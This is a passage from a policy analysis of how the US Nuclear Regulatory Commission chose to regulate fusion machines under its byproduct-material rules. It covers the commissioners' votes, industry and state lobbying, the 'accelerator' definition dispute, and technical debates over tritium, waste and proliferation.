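Hanson's position had changed since November. In a vote sheet quoted by Hogan Lovells, the chair argued that the byproduct framework could cover "a spectrum of hazards and risks" and would be ready "in time for likely application submittals". In the press release announcing the decision, Hanson said that developers needed "as much regulatory certainty as possible", even though fusion's future in the United States was still unclear (NRC, 2023).

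*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-23-0001* was the most reserved of the published votes. Crowell thought that writing the hybrid's criteria would create uncertainty that "could unreasonably inhibit" the technology's development. While acknowledging the ACRS's support for a hybrid, Crowell relied on Part 30's capacity to scale up where necessary. Crowell also noted that Agreement States largely supported the byproduct framework, and wanted them to be able to hand fusion regulation back to the NRC if it became too demanding.

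The commissioners decided against putting every fusion machine in the reactor class because they considered near-term hazards low. That option would also have told developers which category they were in, so certainty cannot explain the whole decision, but it did count against the hybrid option. The states' existing licences made the byproduct option look workable, although they covered only research devices and other machines much smaller than a power plant.

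### What the commissioners put off

Crowell's main reservation concerned weapons material. Neutrons from fusion can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, so someone could in principle make bomb material by placing uranium around a fusion machine. At the November briefing, Crowell had asked whether a machine could be misused in this way. Veil disclaimed expertise on the point but did not accept that description and had not heard of any literature on it. Crowell's vote sheet cites a 2012 paper on the subject by Glaser and Goldston in the journal *Nuclear Fusion*, and two letters in which fusion companies discussed the question.

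The staff's options paper had explicitly left out the question of whether a fusion machine might be a "production facility", the Atomic Energy Act's class for equipment that makes special nuclear material. Crowell wanted the NRC to deal with this during rulemaking. In the decision that Clark recorded on 13 April, the commissioners told the staff to evaluate whether near-term machines needed export controls, design features that prevent misuse or other controls, so they chose the category before getting an answer.

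Crowell also listed waste and physical security as unresolved. The staff had already said that the NRC would need to expand its waste tables to include the radioactive substances important for fusion. The byproduct option was still workable, but the rule would have to fill gaps that the commissioners knew about when they voted.

The decision also allowed for a separate part of the regulations for fusion, which the staff were to consider during the rulemaking. If a design had hazards "sufficiently beyond those of near-term fusion technologies", the staff were to notify the Commission and recommend what to do. The commissioners did not adopt Wright's six characteristics to define "sufficiently".

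It was also unclear whether the choice satisfied the 2019 statute, which required a "technology-inclusive" framework. The Breakthrough Institute (2023), a research group that supports nuclear power, had concluded in March that none of the three options fully complied. Mumgaard had made the same complaint, but only about the hybrid option. After the vote, the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Picks a Regulatory Pathway for Fusion* argued that by emphasizing near-term machines, the commissioners had tacitly admitted that the byproduct rules would not cover everything. The article quotes Caputo telling an industry conference that Congress might eventually need to clarify the treatment of fusion technologies "that we aren't aware of yet". The 2024 amendments kept fusion in the statute, whose definition of an advanced nuclear reactor now covers "a nuclear fission reactor or fusion machine", according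 to the NRC.

### What the hybrid would have changed

The hybrid approach's effect on the first power plants would have depended on where the threshold between the byproduct and reactor categories was set. Under criteria that matched the staff's view of the hazards, the plants would have stayed in the byproduct category. The ACRS suggested a much lower limit for tritium in active use, a tenth of the maximum the staff expected in near-term commercial designs, so some early plants could have been legally classed as reactors.

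A developer in 2023 could not have known which of these views would prevail. Mumgaard wanted a conceptual design for a pilot plant within about 18 months of the November briefing, and Helion needed to start talking to its regulator in 2023, but the staff had until the end of 2027 to complete a framework. Lenders and investors would want to know the category before funding construction, and a careful calculation of accident doses requires a fairly detailed design.

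Crossing the line would also have had far greater consequences than crossing an ordinary safety threshold. A materials licensee that passes the 1 rem threshold for an emergency plan keeps the same regulator and the same kind of licence. A developer whose design became a utilization facility would have moved from state to NRC regulation and taken on the statutory burdens of a reactor licence. Desai considered the switch harsh because it changed the statutory requirements, whereas the NRC can adjust its own regulations over time. Certainty was therefore a reasonable ground for rejecting this version of the hybrid, but it was not the developers' only motive. When asked about the Price-Anderson insurance scheme, both Desai and Mumgaard opposed applying it to fusion.

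The commissioners could have given near-term developers much of the same certainty and still defined an upper limit. Wright's list of six conditions came close to this. If the order had adopted it, a company could have checked its design against the published conditions, and the staff would have known when to raise a concern. Some doubt would have remained, because the dose condition depends on engineering details that developers settle late. But the list would have answered part of the ACRS's objection by requiring someone to show that a large plant had the properties that justified the lighter category.

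## Who lobbied for the accelerator category

The commissioners rejected the hybrid option partly because it would have left developers unsure which category applied to them. Fusion companies, members of Congress and state regulators had all made that argument to the NRC. Two years earlier, the companies had disagreed among themselves, and one later critic of the hybrid option had supported a version of it.

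### How the developers came to agree

The Fusion Industry Association made the campaign's original demand in its 2020 slides, *Building the Fusion Economy*. The association, which then had 22 member companies, wanted policymakers to remove fusion "explicitly and permanently" from the regulatory approach used for fission plants. It preferred Part 30 and the NRC's general radiation protection rules. It cited ITER as a cautionary example, claiming that the French regulator had raised the experiment's cost and lengthened its construction by applying its fission approach. The slides give no figure for either effect.

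The companies set out their positions at an NRC workshop in January 2021, and their slides are in the NRC's *Developing a Regulatory Framework for Fusion Energy Systems* (2021). Tyler Ellis, for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, asked the agency to apply only Part 30 and the radiation protection rules. Ellis accepted that fusion counts as "atomic energy" under the Atomic Energy Act, and so had to argue that it failed the rest of the test for the reactor class, because fusion plants would have no significance for national defence and the effects of a malfunction would stay on the site. Ellis added that emissions-free power would improve public health, an argument that would also exclude fission plants from the reactor class.

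Jeffrey Merrifield, a partner at the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman, warned that classifying fusion machines as reactors would bring export licensing as well as the insurance, ownership and hearing requirements. But he conceded that regulating them as reactors was "legally permissible". He also found it unclear whether the Act gave the NRC a solid long-term basis for regulating commercial fusion under Part 30, and thought Congress might have to legislate.

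Helion wanted tiers. David Kirtley, its chief executive, and Sachin Desai, then a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, proposed that the NRC should leave research devices alone. States would license demonstration machines and low-impact devices as accelerators. The NRC would take over large commercial machines if their risks went beyond what states could regulate. Two months later Kirtley developed the idea in Helion's *Developing a Graded Approach to Fusion Regulation* (2021), a letter copied to Desai and a colleague at Hogan Lovells. It supported "a hybrid, graded approach" and suggested four conditions for staying in a lower tier:

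- If all the loose radioactive material escaped, the public dose would be below about 1 rem, and any leftover heat would need only passive cooling.
- Simple, passive shielding would be enough during operation.
- The waste would all be suitable for a commercial low-level waste site.
- The machine would have no reasonable path to making significant quantities of special nuclear material.

These conditions overlap heavily with the six characteristics that Commissioner Wright listed two years later. Kirtley also saw no safety reason to settle anything before the 2027 deadline.

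By November 2022 Desai was Helion's general counsel and was urging the commissioners to reject the staff's hybrid. Helion's position had changed less than it appears, because the hybrid used the reactor class for its top tier. Kirtley had wanted the top tier to develop from accelerator regulation, and had argued that the reactor class did not cover fusion unless the machine also involved fission. Still, Helion's own tiers, like the hybrid, would have left developers unsure where their machines would fall, and a machine that crossed the line between tiers would have changed regulators.

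The developers also supplied much of the technical evidence the staff heard. According to the agenda in the NRC's *Developing a Regulatory Framework for Commercial Fusion Energy Systems* (2022), a March 2022 meeting began with an hour from Patrick White on identifying fusion's hazards. The association and three of the companies then shared two and a half hours to present their safety case and explain how they would handle tritium. Some of this was unavoidable, since the companies knew their designs best. According to the NRC transcript, Seth Hoedl, the non-profit president who spoke at the November briefing, advised the industry to support independent safety assessments as a second opinion.

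In August 2022, a month before the staff published their draft, the NRC received several letters within two weeks. Helion wrote on 12 August about classifying fusion devices as accelerators. Tom Carper and Shelley Moore Capito, the chair and senior Republican of the Senate committee that oversees the NRC, wrote on 18 August asking it to regulate fusion differently from fission. Helion (2022) publicly welcomed their letter four days later. Hanson replied to Carper that the staff were preparing options (NRC 2022). The NRC's document library also lists a letter from that year in which the Canadian company General Fusion supported the association's general position. The timing may suggest coordination, but the letters do not prove it.

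The Fusion Industry Association (2022) followed with its own letter on 25 August, by which time the industry had a common position. In the letter, which a Pillsbury lawyer sent to the NRC, the association asked the commissioners to license fusion under Part 30 more or less as it stood. It opposed the reactor class and a hybrid, which it feared would be a "potpourri" of frameworks, and it saw no need for a substantial new rule even within Part 30. The association did not repeat Merrifield's doubt about the legal basis. It wrote that existing law already gave the Commission "ample discretion", though it offered to help if the agency wanted Congress to clarify the point.

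### Congress and the state regulators

On 8 February 2023, House Fusion Caucus members Lori Trahan, Donald Beyer, Jay Obernolte and Charles Fleischmann, two from each party, wrote to Hanson. They accepted that the Act let the Commission choose any of the staff's three options, and leaned towards the byproduct option without demanding it. They criticised the hybrid most plainly, because they thought it would confuse developers and delay pilot plants. They warned that companies might build in other countries, pointed to Britain's decision not to regulate fusion like fission, and asked the NRC to tell Congress if the statute stood in the way. The association had made most of these points six months earlier.

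State regulators had their own reasons for supporting the accelerator category. Megan Shober had told the commissioners in November that Wisconsin wanted to keep jurisdiction over the machines and materials it already regulated. The Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors wrote the March 2023 letter endorsing the positions of Caputo and Baran (CRCPD 2023). Its committee on nuclear power expected a typical start-up to build a research machine, then a demonstration plant and then a power plant. Under a hybrid approach, the company might have to change regulators between stages.

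The committee gave SHINE, a Wisconsin company with a facility for producing medical isotopes, as an example of divided oversight. The NRC regulates the production facility, while the state regulates the gauges and radiography equipment that contractors use on the same site. The committee saw no clear safety benefit in this division. It also argued that states would find it hard to invest in fusion expertise if they might lose oversight of the larger machines to the NRC.

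The CRCPD committee believed that plants larger than those the states had licensed would require more staff but no new technical capabilities. Shober had been less confident in November, when Wisconsin urgently needed guidance on tritium handling and lacked the resources to assess credible accidents.

Jeffrey Semancik, the Connecticut official who chaired the committee, copied the covering email to Shober and Michael Hua. A Helion letter of August 2024 lists Hua among the company's staff. The email does not show where Hua worked in March 2023, or whether Hua helped write the letter it accompanied.

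### Testing the association's arguments

The association's first argument was that Part 30 suited the technology, because the NRC had used it for decades to regulate tritium, radiation during operation and low-level waste. According to the NRC transcript, Desai illustrated the argument for the commissioners with a hypothetical company that ran a fusion machine on deuterium alone to make tritium and helium-3 for sale. Hardly anyone would question that Part 30 applied to that company, Desai said, and asked why it should face stricter rules if it switched to a mixture of deuterium and helium-3, which has less radiological impact, and sold electricity instead.

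The thought experiment is an argument against any category that depends on a machine's purpose. It is less useful on scale, which worried the ACRS, and most private designs use tritium as fuel. The Fusion Industry Association called the hazards well understood, then opposed a new rule because nobody had operated a complete fusion power plant. Both statements can be true, but the lack of operating experience gives a regulator reason to be cautious about the claim that the hazards are well understood.

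The association argued that every fusion device met the NRC's definition of an accelerator, which is true only if "accelerating" and the energy threshold are read broadly. It also argued that courts allow the NRC unusually wide discretion, citing appeals court decisions from 1968 and 1989. That argument was reasonable, but the law permitted the accelerator category without favoring it. As Merrifield had already conceded, the same discretion would have let the NRC classify fusion devices as reactors.

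The case for speed was better, because developers planned to start detailed design of their first commercial plants within 12 to 18 months and Part 30 was already in use. The commissioners did order a rule for the byproduct option, which the NRC took almost three years to propose, but developers could apply for licences in the meantime. The urgency came from the companies' commercial plans. In early 2021, Kirtley had been content to use all the time Congress allowed.

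The warning that companies would build abroad also had some basis. Edward Lewis-Smith, a British official, told the commissioners in November that his government had decided in June to keep fusion under its health and safety and environmental regulators. A developer could therefore expect to avoid reactor rules in Britain. But the association named no company that had moved or planned to. Commonwealth was already building an $800 million facility in Massachusetts, though it was still looking for a site for its first power plant. The association also wrote that economic considerations "should not drive" the decision.

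Classifying fusion machines as reactors would have directly affected the companies' finances. Mumgaard told the commissioners that Commonwealth's investors included foreign financial institutions, so the limits on foreign ownership were a practical concern. The association described those limits, along with Price-Anderson insurance and longer licensing, as unnecessary burdens, but did not estimate their cost.

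### What Congress settled in section 205

The legal doubt that Merrifield had raised in 2021 remained after the commissioners' vote. To resolve it, the association urged the NRC in a May 2024 letter to copy into its rules the definition of "fusion machine" from a House bill, the Atomic Energy Advancement Act. The House had already passed the bill, and a Senate bill introduced in April had similar wording.

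Congress enacted its definition that July in section 205 of the ADVANCE Act. The section added fusion to the accelerator clause of the Atomic Energy Act, which now covers material made radioactive by an accelerator, "including by use of a fusion machine". It also exempted fusion from the for-use test, which had made activated steel hard to classify.

Section 205 also required the NRC to report to Congress within a year on how it might license mass-manufactured fusion machines. In *Limited-scope Rulemaking on the Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2024), Helion wrote that it expected to mass-produce its generators as soon as the early 2030s and wanted a quicker alternative to licensing each site separately. It suggested that the NRC start thinking about a "fusion generator registry".

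The Act codifies the Commission's decision, as the Clean Air Task Force says, but only for the radioactive material. The amendments the NRC lists do not change the definition of a utilization facility, and the 2019 statute still groups fusion machines with advanced reactors. A future Commission could apparently still write a rule that put an unusually hazardous fusion machine in the reactor class. In 2020 the association had asked for fusion to be permanently removed from that class, but Congress did not go that far.

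### The dispute over the word "accelerator"

The NRC still had to decide whether its own definition of an accelerator should include fusion machines. The wording changed several times:

| Date | Who proposed it | Treatment of fusion machines |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Fusion Industry Association | Accelerators, "including fusion machines" |
| March 2024 | NRC staff | Accelerators that induce plasma fusion count as fusion systems |
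| August 2024 | NRC staff | The term "does not include fusion machines" |
| December 2024 | NRC staff | Several options, with a recommendation that the association opposed |
| February 2026 | NRC | Accelerators, "including fusion machines" |

The association objected to the March 2024 version because it classified some fusion machines as accelerators without making clear that all of them were. The staff had also proposed deleting the 1 MeV threshold, the part of the definition that fits a tokamak least well. The association argued in its May letter to the NRC that the threshold should stay, because no expected fusion machine would produce particles below that energy and the definition might otherwise cover devices that were not accelerators.

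On 1 August 2024, Helion asked for a sentence stating that the term "particle accelerator" includes fusion machines. Two weeks later, and five weeks after the ADVANCE Act became law, the staff presented a draft stating that it does not. The Fusion Industry Association inferred in *NRC Proposed Definition of Particle Accelerator* (2024) that the staff wanted to separate fusion developers, who would follow the new list of application items, from other accelerator users, who would follow the existing ones.

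Either wording would have kept fusion under Part 30, because Congress had already classed fusion's radioactive products as byproduct material. But the association's concern about litigation was reasonable. The NRC had to copy into its rules the statutory phrase that counts fusion machines as accelerators. With the staff's draft, another definition would have excluded them, and someone challenging a licence could have exploited the contradiction.

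The Fusion Industry Association (2025) took this further in a letter to David Wright, by then the NRC's chairman. It cited *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, in which the Supreme Court told courts in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. The association had relied on the NRC's wide discretion in 2022, but now that Congress had adopted language the association liked, it wanted the agency to follow that language closely.

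States license the radioactive material in a fusion device and register the machine as an accelerator. If the NRC had decided that fusion machines were not accelerators, states might have had to write new regulations to stay compatible with the federal ones. The Fusion Industry Association reported that some states feared for their Agreement State status. In February 2025, the board of the Organization of Agreement States wrote to the NRC about the draft rule's treatment of accelerators and fusion machines.

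The label also had value outside the NRC. Helion expected an explicit definition to help developers deal with other regulators and the public. The NRC proposed one in 2026, and Power Magazine reported that the association welcomed it because the long legal history of accelerator regulation could then "inform fusion regulation". The label might influence a local planning board or a court even where it changed none of the NRC's requirements.

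The association also proposed its own way to separate the two groups of applicants. One paragraph of the existing rules contains the 1 rem test for emergency plans, and the association wanted to limit that paragraph to applications involving accelerators "that are not fusion machines". Read literally, the change would have exempted fusion machines from the test, along with every applicant that had no accelerator. The association called it a "minor amendment" and may not have intended this effect. The NRC kept the test for fusion in its 2026 proposal.

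Other requests in the 2024 letters had more to do with running costs. The staff's draft guidance would have required a physical count of all licensed material twice a year. Helion and the association objected that each count could shut a power plant for days or weeks and expose workers to radiation. They said models could estimate the tritium inside the machine instead. The association also wanted a broad definition of research machines, whose operators do not have to submit an environmental report. Under one of its proposed tests, a machine could sell electricity and still count as research if sales of energy and of services other than research and training covered no more than 75 percent of its annual costs. Energy could make up no more than half of the permitted sales. The association took these limits from existing law on research reactors.

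The staff did not change their position on the definition. They sent the commissioners a draft rule on 11 December 2024, and NRC (2025) told the association that the staff's recommendation did not directly match the association's approach. The association asked the commissioners to adopt the staff's alternative, Option 2, which added the words "including fusion machines". Helion wrote in February, and Lubinski (2025), the director of the NRC's materials office, replied that the company could comment again if the commissioners approved a proposed rule.

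The rule the NRC proposed a year later contains the phrase the association had suggested in July 2023. The NRC explained that Congress had made fusion machines "a subset of particle accelerators" for the byproduct definition. The agency asked the public whether changing the accelerator definition might have unintended effects, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC opens comment period for fusion regulatory changes*. Pillsbury, which had sent the association's letters, considered the proposal broadly consistent with the approach the NRC had already announced.

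### Lobbying, state precedent or technical merit?

At least two people worked for the NRC and later for Helion. Andrew Proffitt appeared at the November 2022 briefing as an NRC project manager, according to the NRC transcript. By August 2024 Proffitt was Helion's regulatory policy lead and signed its letter on the definition. Desai began a career in nuclear regulation at the NRC before working at Hogan Lovells and Helion. Such moves give a company people who know how the agency works, but they do not show that Helion won the decision that way. Two months after the briefing, the NRC staff recommended the hybrid that Helion had opposed.

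The staff and the ACRS put up the best-documented resistance to the byproduct option. Hoedl wanted wider consultation before the NRC chose a category, but did not ask for a particular one. The Breakthrough Institute criticised all three options, but its own proposal, "Option 2+", was a variant of the byproduct approach that would have required extending the 2027 deadline. The commissioners therefore heard the case for an upper limit mainly from their own advisers, while developers, members of Congress and state officials argued against the hybrid.

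Technical merit best explains why the commissioners rejected the reactor class for all fusion machines. The British government had reached a similar view. Richard Hawryluk, of the US Department of Energy, told the commissioners that a National Academies study had found the traditional reactor rules poorly suited to fusion. Neither government was neutral, since both were promoting fusion, but they were not companies seeking a cheaper licence. State precedent then made Part 30 look like a working alternative, at least for small machines.

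Merit explains less about the rejection of the hybrid, and lobbying probably mattered more. The staff and the ACRS had considered the same hazards and wanted a boundary, though they disagreed about where to put it. Hanson had doubted Part 30 in November but voted for it after the caucus and the state officials sent their letters. He gave timing as one of his reasons, as the developers had. Caputo's published vote or the evidence from Wisconsin could also have changed his mind. All five commissioners, appointed from both parties, reached the same result.

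The campaign may have had little effect on the first power plants, because the staff expected to license near-term machines under Part 30 even with a hybrid. In 2023 it mainly stopped the NRC from defining in advance which fusion machines would be too hazardous for Part 30. The association's influence is easiest to trace in the later dispute over the definition, when the NRC proposed the association's phrase after the staff had recommended something else. But Congress had by then placed fusion in the accelerator clause.

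## Whether fusion's hazards fit the category

The commissioners set no upper limit on the accelerator category, so whether it suits a fusion power plant depends on how hazardous the plant is. The NRC wrote its 2026 proposal for "near-term" machines, which it defined by five characteristics instead of a date. These match the first five of the six conditions Commissioner Wright listed in 2023: no fissile material, reactions that stop unaided, no need for active cooling after shutdown, low doses from credible accidents (for example, below 1 rem offsite) and a need for active systems to sustain fusion. The NRC believes that every known approach to fusion has all five. The proposal would not require applicants to prove that their machines have these characteristics, but an applicant with a large stock of loose radioactive material must either calculate the offsite dose or submit an emergency plan.

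In October 2022, the ACRS had objected to similar claims in the staff's draft. It accepted that today's experiments pose little hazard because they hold little tritium, run in short pulses and cause little activation. But it argued that the hazard changes once a machine sustains fusion at the scale of a power plant, because of activation, tritium breeding, radioactive dust and high temperatures. The committee thought it incorrect to state categorically that such a plant's radiological hazards are much lower than those of today's large reactors.

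### What both sides accept

The ACRS did not dispute that fusion machines lack fissile material, stop by themselves and need active systems to run, though the last two properties are nearly the same. All three follow from the physics of fusion, so they apply to a power plant as much as to a laboratory device.

They are less informative about the radioactive material already on the site. Duncan White of the NRC staff told the commissioners at the November 2022 briefing, according to the NRC transcript, that in magnetic designs only a fraction of the tritium is in the plasma at any moment. A large portion is in the system that recovers, processes and stores it. If that system caught fire, shutting off the plasma would not put the fire out. The staff and the ACRS agreed that the key safety function is confinement, which means keeping tritium and activated dust inside their barriers.

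The claims about cooling and accident doses are predictions about particular designs, and most of the disagreement was over these.

### Counting the tritium

The ACRS considered Part 30 appropriate for machines with an "active" tritium inventory below about 10 grams. A power plant burns far more than that, about 56 kilograms for each gigawatt-year of heat. The figure follows from the energy of the reaction, 17.6 MeV, or 2.82 × 10⁻¹² joules. A gigawatt-year is 3.16 × 10¹⁶ joules, and a tritium atom weighs 5.01 × 10⁻²⁴ grams:

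3.16 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 2.82 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 1.12 × 10²⁸ reactions

1.12 × 10²⁸ × 5.01 × 10⁻²⁴ g ≈ 56,000 g

Mumgaard told the commissioners that ARC, Commonwealth Fusion Systems' planned power plant, would produce about 400 megawatts of heat. At full power it would burn about 22 kilograms of tritium a year, or 61 grams a day. Because the plant would breed new tritium as it ran, it could keep much less than a year's supply on site.

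The NRC staff argued in their *Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (7 November 2022) that the older safety studies assumed larger machines with kilograms of tritium, while near-term designs would need less than 100 grams. They promised to consider the proposed limits.

In 2026 the NRC reported that fusion companies expected to hold 5 to 10 million curies of tritium. This is about 500 to 1,000 grams, since the NRC equates ITER's maximum of 4,000 grams with about 40 million curies.

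| Tritium | Who gave the figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 g or less | NRC staff, 2022 | The vacuum chamber of a near-term plant |
| Under 10 g | ACRS, 2022 | The "active inventory" suited to Part 30 |
| Under 100 g | NRC staff, 2022 | The plant in one passage, "particularly the active inventory" in another |
| Around 1,000 g | ACRS, 2022 | The active inventory of a power plant |
| 500 to 1,000 g | Companies, reported by the NRC in 2026 | Apparently all the tritium on the site |
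| 4,000 g | NRC, 2026 | The maximum at ITER |

The companies' figure is 50 to 100 times the ACRS limit, but the two refer to different inventories. The NRC attached the companies' figure to a list of places where a site may hold tritium, including storage and the structural materials. The ACRS limited only the active inventory. It did not define that term, but it inferred from the rate of consumption that a power plant's active inventory would be near a kilogram. The plasma could not hold that much, so the committee must have been counting at least the tritium moving through the fuel system.

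On that reading, a plant with 500 grams of tritium would meet the limit only if at least 98 percent of it was in storage. ARC would burn 10 grams in less than four hours, so its fuel system would have to recover and return unburned tritium in less time than that. At the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor in Princeton, half the tritium was in process, according to Richard Hawryluk, who headed the project. A plant that burns deuterium and tritium would therefore probably exceed the ACRS limit, but the published figures do not show by how much. If "active" covered only tritium in the vacuum chamber, the same plant would have a hundredth of the amount allowed.

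If "less than 100 grams" covered the whole plant, as one passage suggests, the staff's estimate of the expected stock rose at least fivefold between their reply and the 2026 proposal.

The ACRS also set a limit on activation. It wanted the wall's total neutron exposure to stay below about 0.01 megawatt-years per square metre, or the damage to the metal below 0.1 displacements per atom (the average number of times each atom is knocked out of place). A wall exposed to one megawatt of neutrons per square metre would exceed the first limit in less than four days, or in about five weeks at a tenth of that load. A deuterium-tritium plant that ran for years would fail this test however little tritium it held. Better materials, which the staff hoped would reduce activation, would barely help a plant pass, because both measures track neutron exposure rather than how radioactive the metal becomes.

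In a letter of 8 December 2022, after the briefing, the committee again asked for an upper limit on the hazardous material a machine could hold under Part 30.

### What would keep an accident below 1 rem?

The ACRS wrote that a plant must release less than about 50 grams of tritium, even in the worst case, to avoid an evacuation. This limit is close to the NRC's own test, since federal evacuation guidelines also start at 1 rem. Fifty grams is 5 to 10 percent of the tritium that companies now expect a plant to hold. A plant with only 100 grams would have to release half of it to reach that limit.

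A larger stock of tritium does not necessarily lead to a larger release. Hawryluk told the commissioners that the Princeton machine had 5 grams on site and ITER would have 4 kilograms, but that detailed analysis found no need for emergency planning at either. Hawryluk attributed this to engineering controls, safety procedures and keeping the tritium in separate places. Mumgaard made a similar point against the hybrid option and added that many facilities already hold 10 grams.

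This is a good argument against a limit based on tritium alone. But it also means that a low accident dose depends on engineering and is not inherent to fusion. ITER's designers had to engineer for it and satisfy the French nuclear regulator. A US developer would have to achieve something similar under a category that requires less analysis in advance.

The staff relied on information from developers when they told the ACRS that they expected doses below 1 rem. Desai gave the commissioners one such calculation, for Helion's planned 50-megawatt machine. If the entire vacuum vessel turned to dust and escaped into the air, which Desai considered partly physically impossible, the highest public dose would be 11.3 millirem, about a ninth of the annual public limit. That is reassuring about the machine, but the calculation leaves out the tritium stored elsewhere on the site. Helion plans to fuse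 deuterium with helium-3, a light form of helium, and would still produce tritium that it would have to store safely.

Tritium can also leak slowly, because it passes through metal. The ACRS noted that the rate rises exponentially with temperature, so tritium will be harder to contain in a hot power plant than in today's experiments. One gram, spread evenly, would bring roughly 500 billion litres of water up to the federal drinking-water limit of 20,000 picocuries per litre, and ARC would burn more than 20 kilograms a year. The NRC's ordinary limits on public doses apply to leaks in either category, so the risk of leaks is more a reason to examine the tritium system closely than an argument for the reactor class.

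### Decay heat, magnets and dust

The NRC cites a 1995 European safety assessment to support its claim that fusion structures need no active cooling after shutdown. The ACRS had cited the same assessment as evidence that power-plant-scale fusion poses risks to public health and safety.

The committee put decay heat in a deuterium-tritium plant at 0.01 to 1 megawatt per cubic metre. The figures for fission are about 0.03 to 0.08 for gas-cooled reactors and 0.5 to 1 for the common water-cooled kind. The top of the fusion range applies to the armour, which may be tungsten, that faces the plasma. The bottom applies to material deep in the blanket, the layer where the plant breeds tritium.

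These figures are for heat per unit volume, so the total depends on how much material there is at each level. At the top of the range, armour one centimetre thick would produce 10 kilowatts per square metre of wall, and some of that heat could spread into cooler structures behind it. A fission core producing the same heat per unit volume is metres across, and its centre has no cooler structure beside it. The comparison therefore shows that designers must plan for the heat, as the ACRS said, but it does not show that a fusion machine would melt without pumps. The committee acknowledged that melting depends on the design. The staff's reply did not dispute the committee's figures or offer others.

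Other sources of energy could also damage the barriers. A power plant's magnets might store 10 to 100 gigajoules, while a tonne of TNT releases about 4. The ACRS warned that an electrical arc in a magnet could melt nearby structures, including confinement barriers. At the briefing, Mumgaard said Commonwealth had seen many magnets "quench", or lose their superconductivity and release their stored energy as heat. Parts of a magnet sometimes melted, but Mumgaard knew of no test or analysis in which the vacuum vessel had breached. This only partly answered the committee, because a quench differs from an arc. Mumgaard argued more convincingly that the safety analysis already assumes a breach, whatever causes it.

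The NRC staff and the ACRS also disagreed about what would happen after a breach. In their September 2022 draft, the staff expected air to rush in faster than tritium could diffuse out, which would limit the initial release. They cited a safety analysis of the Joint European Torus (JET), an experiment in Britain. The ACRS replied that JET was a poor guide because it had no significant activation and no hot, actively cooled blanket. In a power plant, the incoming air could react with hot surfaces and dust, and the heat could help tritium and activated dust escape. Researchers had studied such events in experiments in Japan and in analyses for ITER. The ACRS was right that JET's results do not transfer directly to a power plant, but how much material would escape from one depends on its design.

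### Waste depends on what the machine is made of

The staff became more cautious about waste between September and November 2022. In the draft, they wrote that fusion devices would produce no long-lived, highly radioactive waste that had to cool before disposal. In their reply to the ACRS, they wrote that fusion systems may use materials, including certain steels, vanadium alloys and silicon carbide, that avoid such waste. They still expected mostly low-level waste, but acknowledged that some designs might produce waste above Class C, the most radioactive class that normally qualifies for burial near the surface.

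The ACRS had warned that developers would have to use existing alloys until low-activation materials were available, and that impurities in those alloys could push waste above Class C. Kathryn McCarthy, who directs the US contribution to ITER, told the commissioners much the same about steel, according to the NRC transcript. But fusion would not produce transuranics, the elements heavier than uranium that account for much of the long-lived hazard in spent fission fuel.

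Mumgaard argued that developers can choose how much waste they make. In a fission reactor the waste comes from the fuel, whereas in a fusion machine it comes from the materials the designer puts in the path of the neutrons. A designer can choose a material that stays radioactive for longer but improves the plant's economics, or the reverse. This lets developers reduce the problem, but it also means that knowing a first plant uses fusion isn't enough to predict its waste reliably.

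Changing the fuel would reduce the neutrons but not eliminate them. White told the commissioners that even fuels whose main reaction produces no neutrons produce some through side reactions. The ACRS added that such fuels need higher temperatures and better confinement.

In 2026 the NRC said it still lacked the information to determine which radioactive substances would matter most in fusion waste. It also asked the public whether it should write guidance on disposing of large volumes of low-activity waste, and on reusing or recycling it. Both questions would have remained open even if the NRC had classed fusion machines as reactors.

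### Could a fusion plant make weapons material?

The NRC's description of near-term machines leaves out Wright's sixth condition, which concerned special nuclear material and the risk of proliferation.

If 1 percent of the neutrons from ARC's fusion reactions turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, the plant would make about 18 kilograms of plutonium a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, treats 8 kilograms as a significant quantity, the approximate amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. An operator would have to install the uranium and extract the plutonium, so the risk comes from deliberate misuse rather than normal operation.

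The 2012 paper by Glaser and Goldston that Crowell cited covers three such risks. In clandestine production, a state uses a hidden facility. In covert production, an operator secretly misuses a declared one. In breakout, a state stops hiding its intentions and races to make material before others can respond.

The NRC proposed no new export controls for fusion machines in 2026. It reasoned that it generally controls the export of nuclear equipment that requires IAEA safeguards, meaning inspection and accounting. Fusion machines neither use nor produce the nuclear material that safeguards cover, so they don't need safeguards, and the Department of Commerce controls their export. The United States has already sent fusion equipment to ITER on this basis. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate export controls, also explicitly excludes fusion reactors from its list of equipment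 that requires safeguards. If the NRC took over control of these exports, the law would require IAEA safeguards on each machine, which would conflict with the international arrangements.

Existing controls cover some of the materials and equipment. The NRC licenses exports of tritium, which has uses in nuclear weapons, while the Commerce Department controls lithium-6 and equipment for producing and handling tritium. The NRC says safeguards would apply automatically if an operator put nuclear material around a fusion machine.

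That reasoning is sound on which agency controls exports but less convincing on misuse. It starts from a machine that contains no nuclear material, whereas Crowell had asked what would happen if someone added it. In covert production, the operator would conceal the uranium whose presence is supposed to trigger safeguards. Inspectors would need some other way to find it, such as access to the plant or a design that made the change easy to see. In a breakout, the state would act openly, so how quickly it could modify the plant would matter more than detection.

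The commissioners had asked about both export controls and design features that make misuse harder. One of the company letters that Crowell cited had suggested such features alongside existing export controls. The NRC's 2026 discussion of export controls does not assess design features, though the agency did ask the public whether it should propose export controls for fusion machines.

### What only a working plant can show

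A detailed design, with calculations, could settle some of these disputes by showing how much tritium the plant would store, how it would divide up that tritium and whether its structures could cool without pumps. The developer would also have to specify the alloys, which would narrow the estimates of waste.

Other quantities have to be learned from operating experience, including how much tritium soaks into the walls over years, how much dust builds up, and how often seals and pumps fail under heat and neutron radiation. In 2026 the NRC acknowledged that nobody had yet determined the uncertainties in calculating a fusion machine's radioactive inventory. Wisconsin has already met this problem on a smaller scale. According to the NRC transcript, Megan Shober said regulators there could not measure activation products directly and had to rely on calculations. The state therefore looked for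 other ways to limit them, based on how long an accelerator's beam was on.

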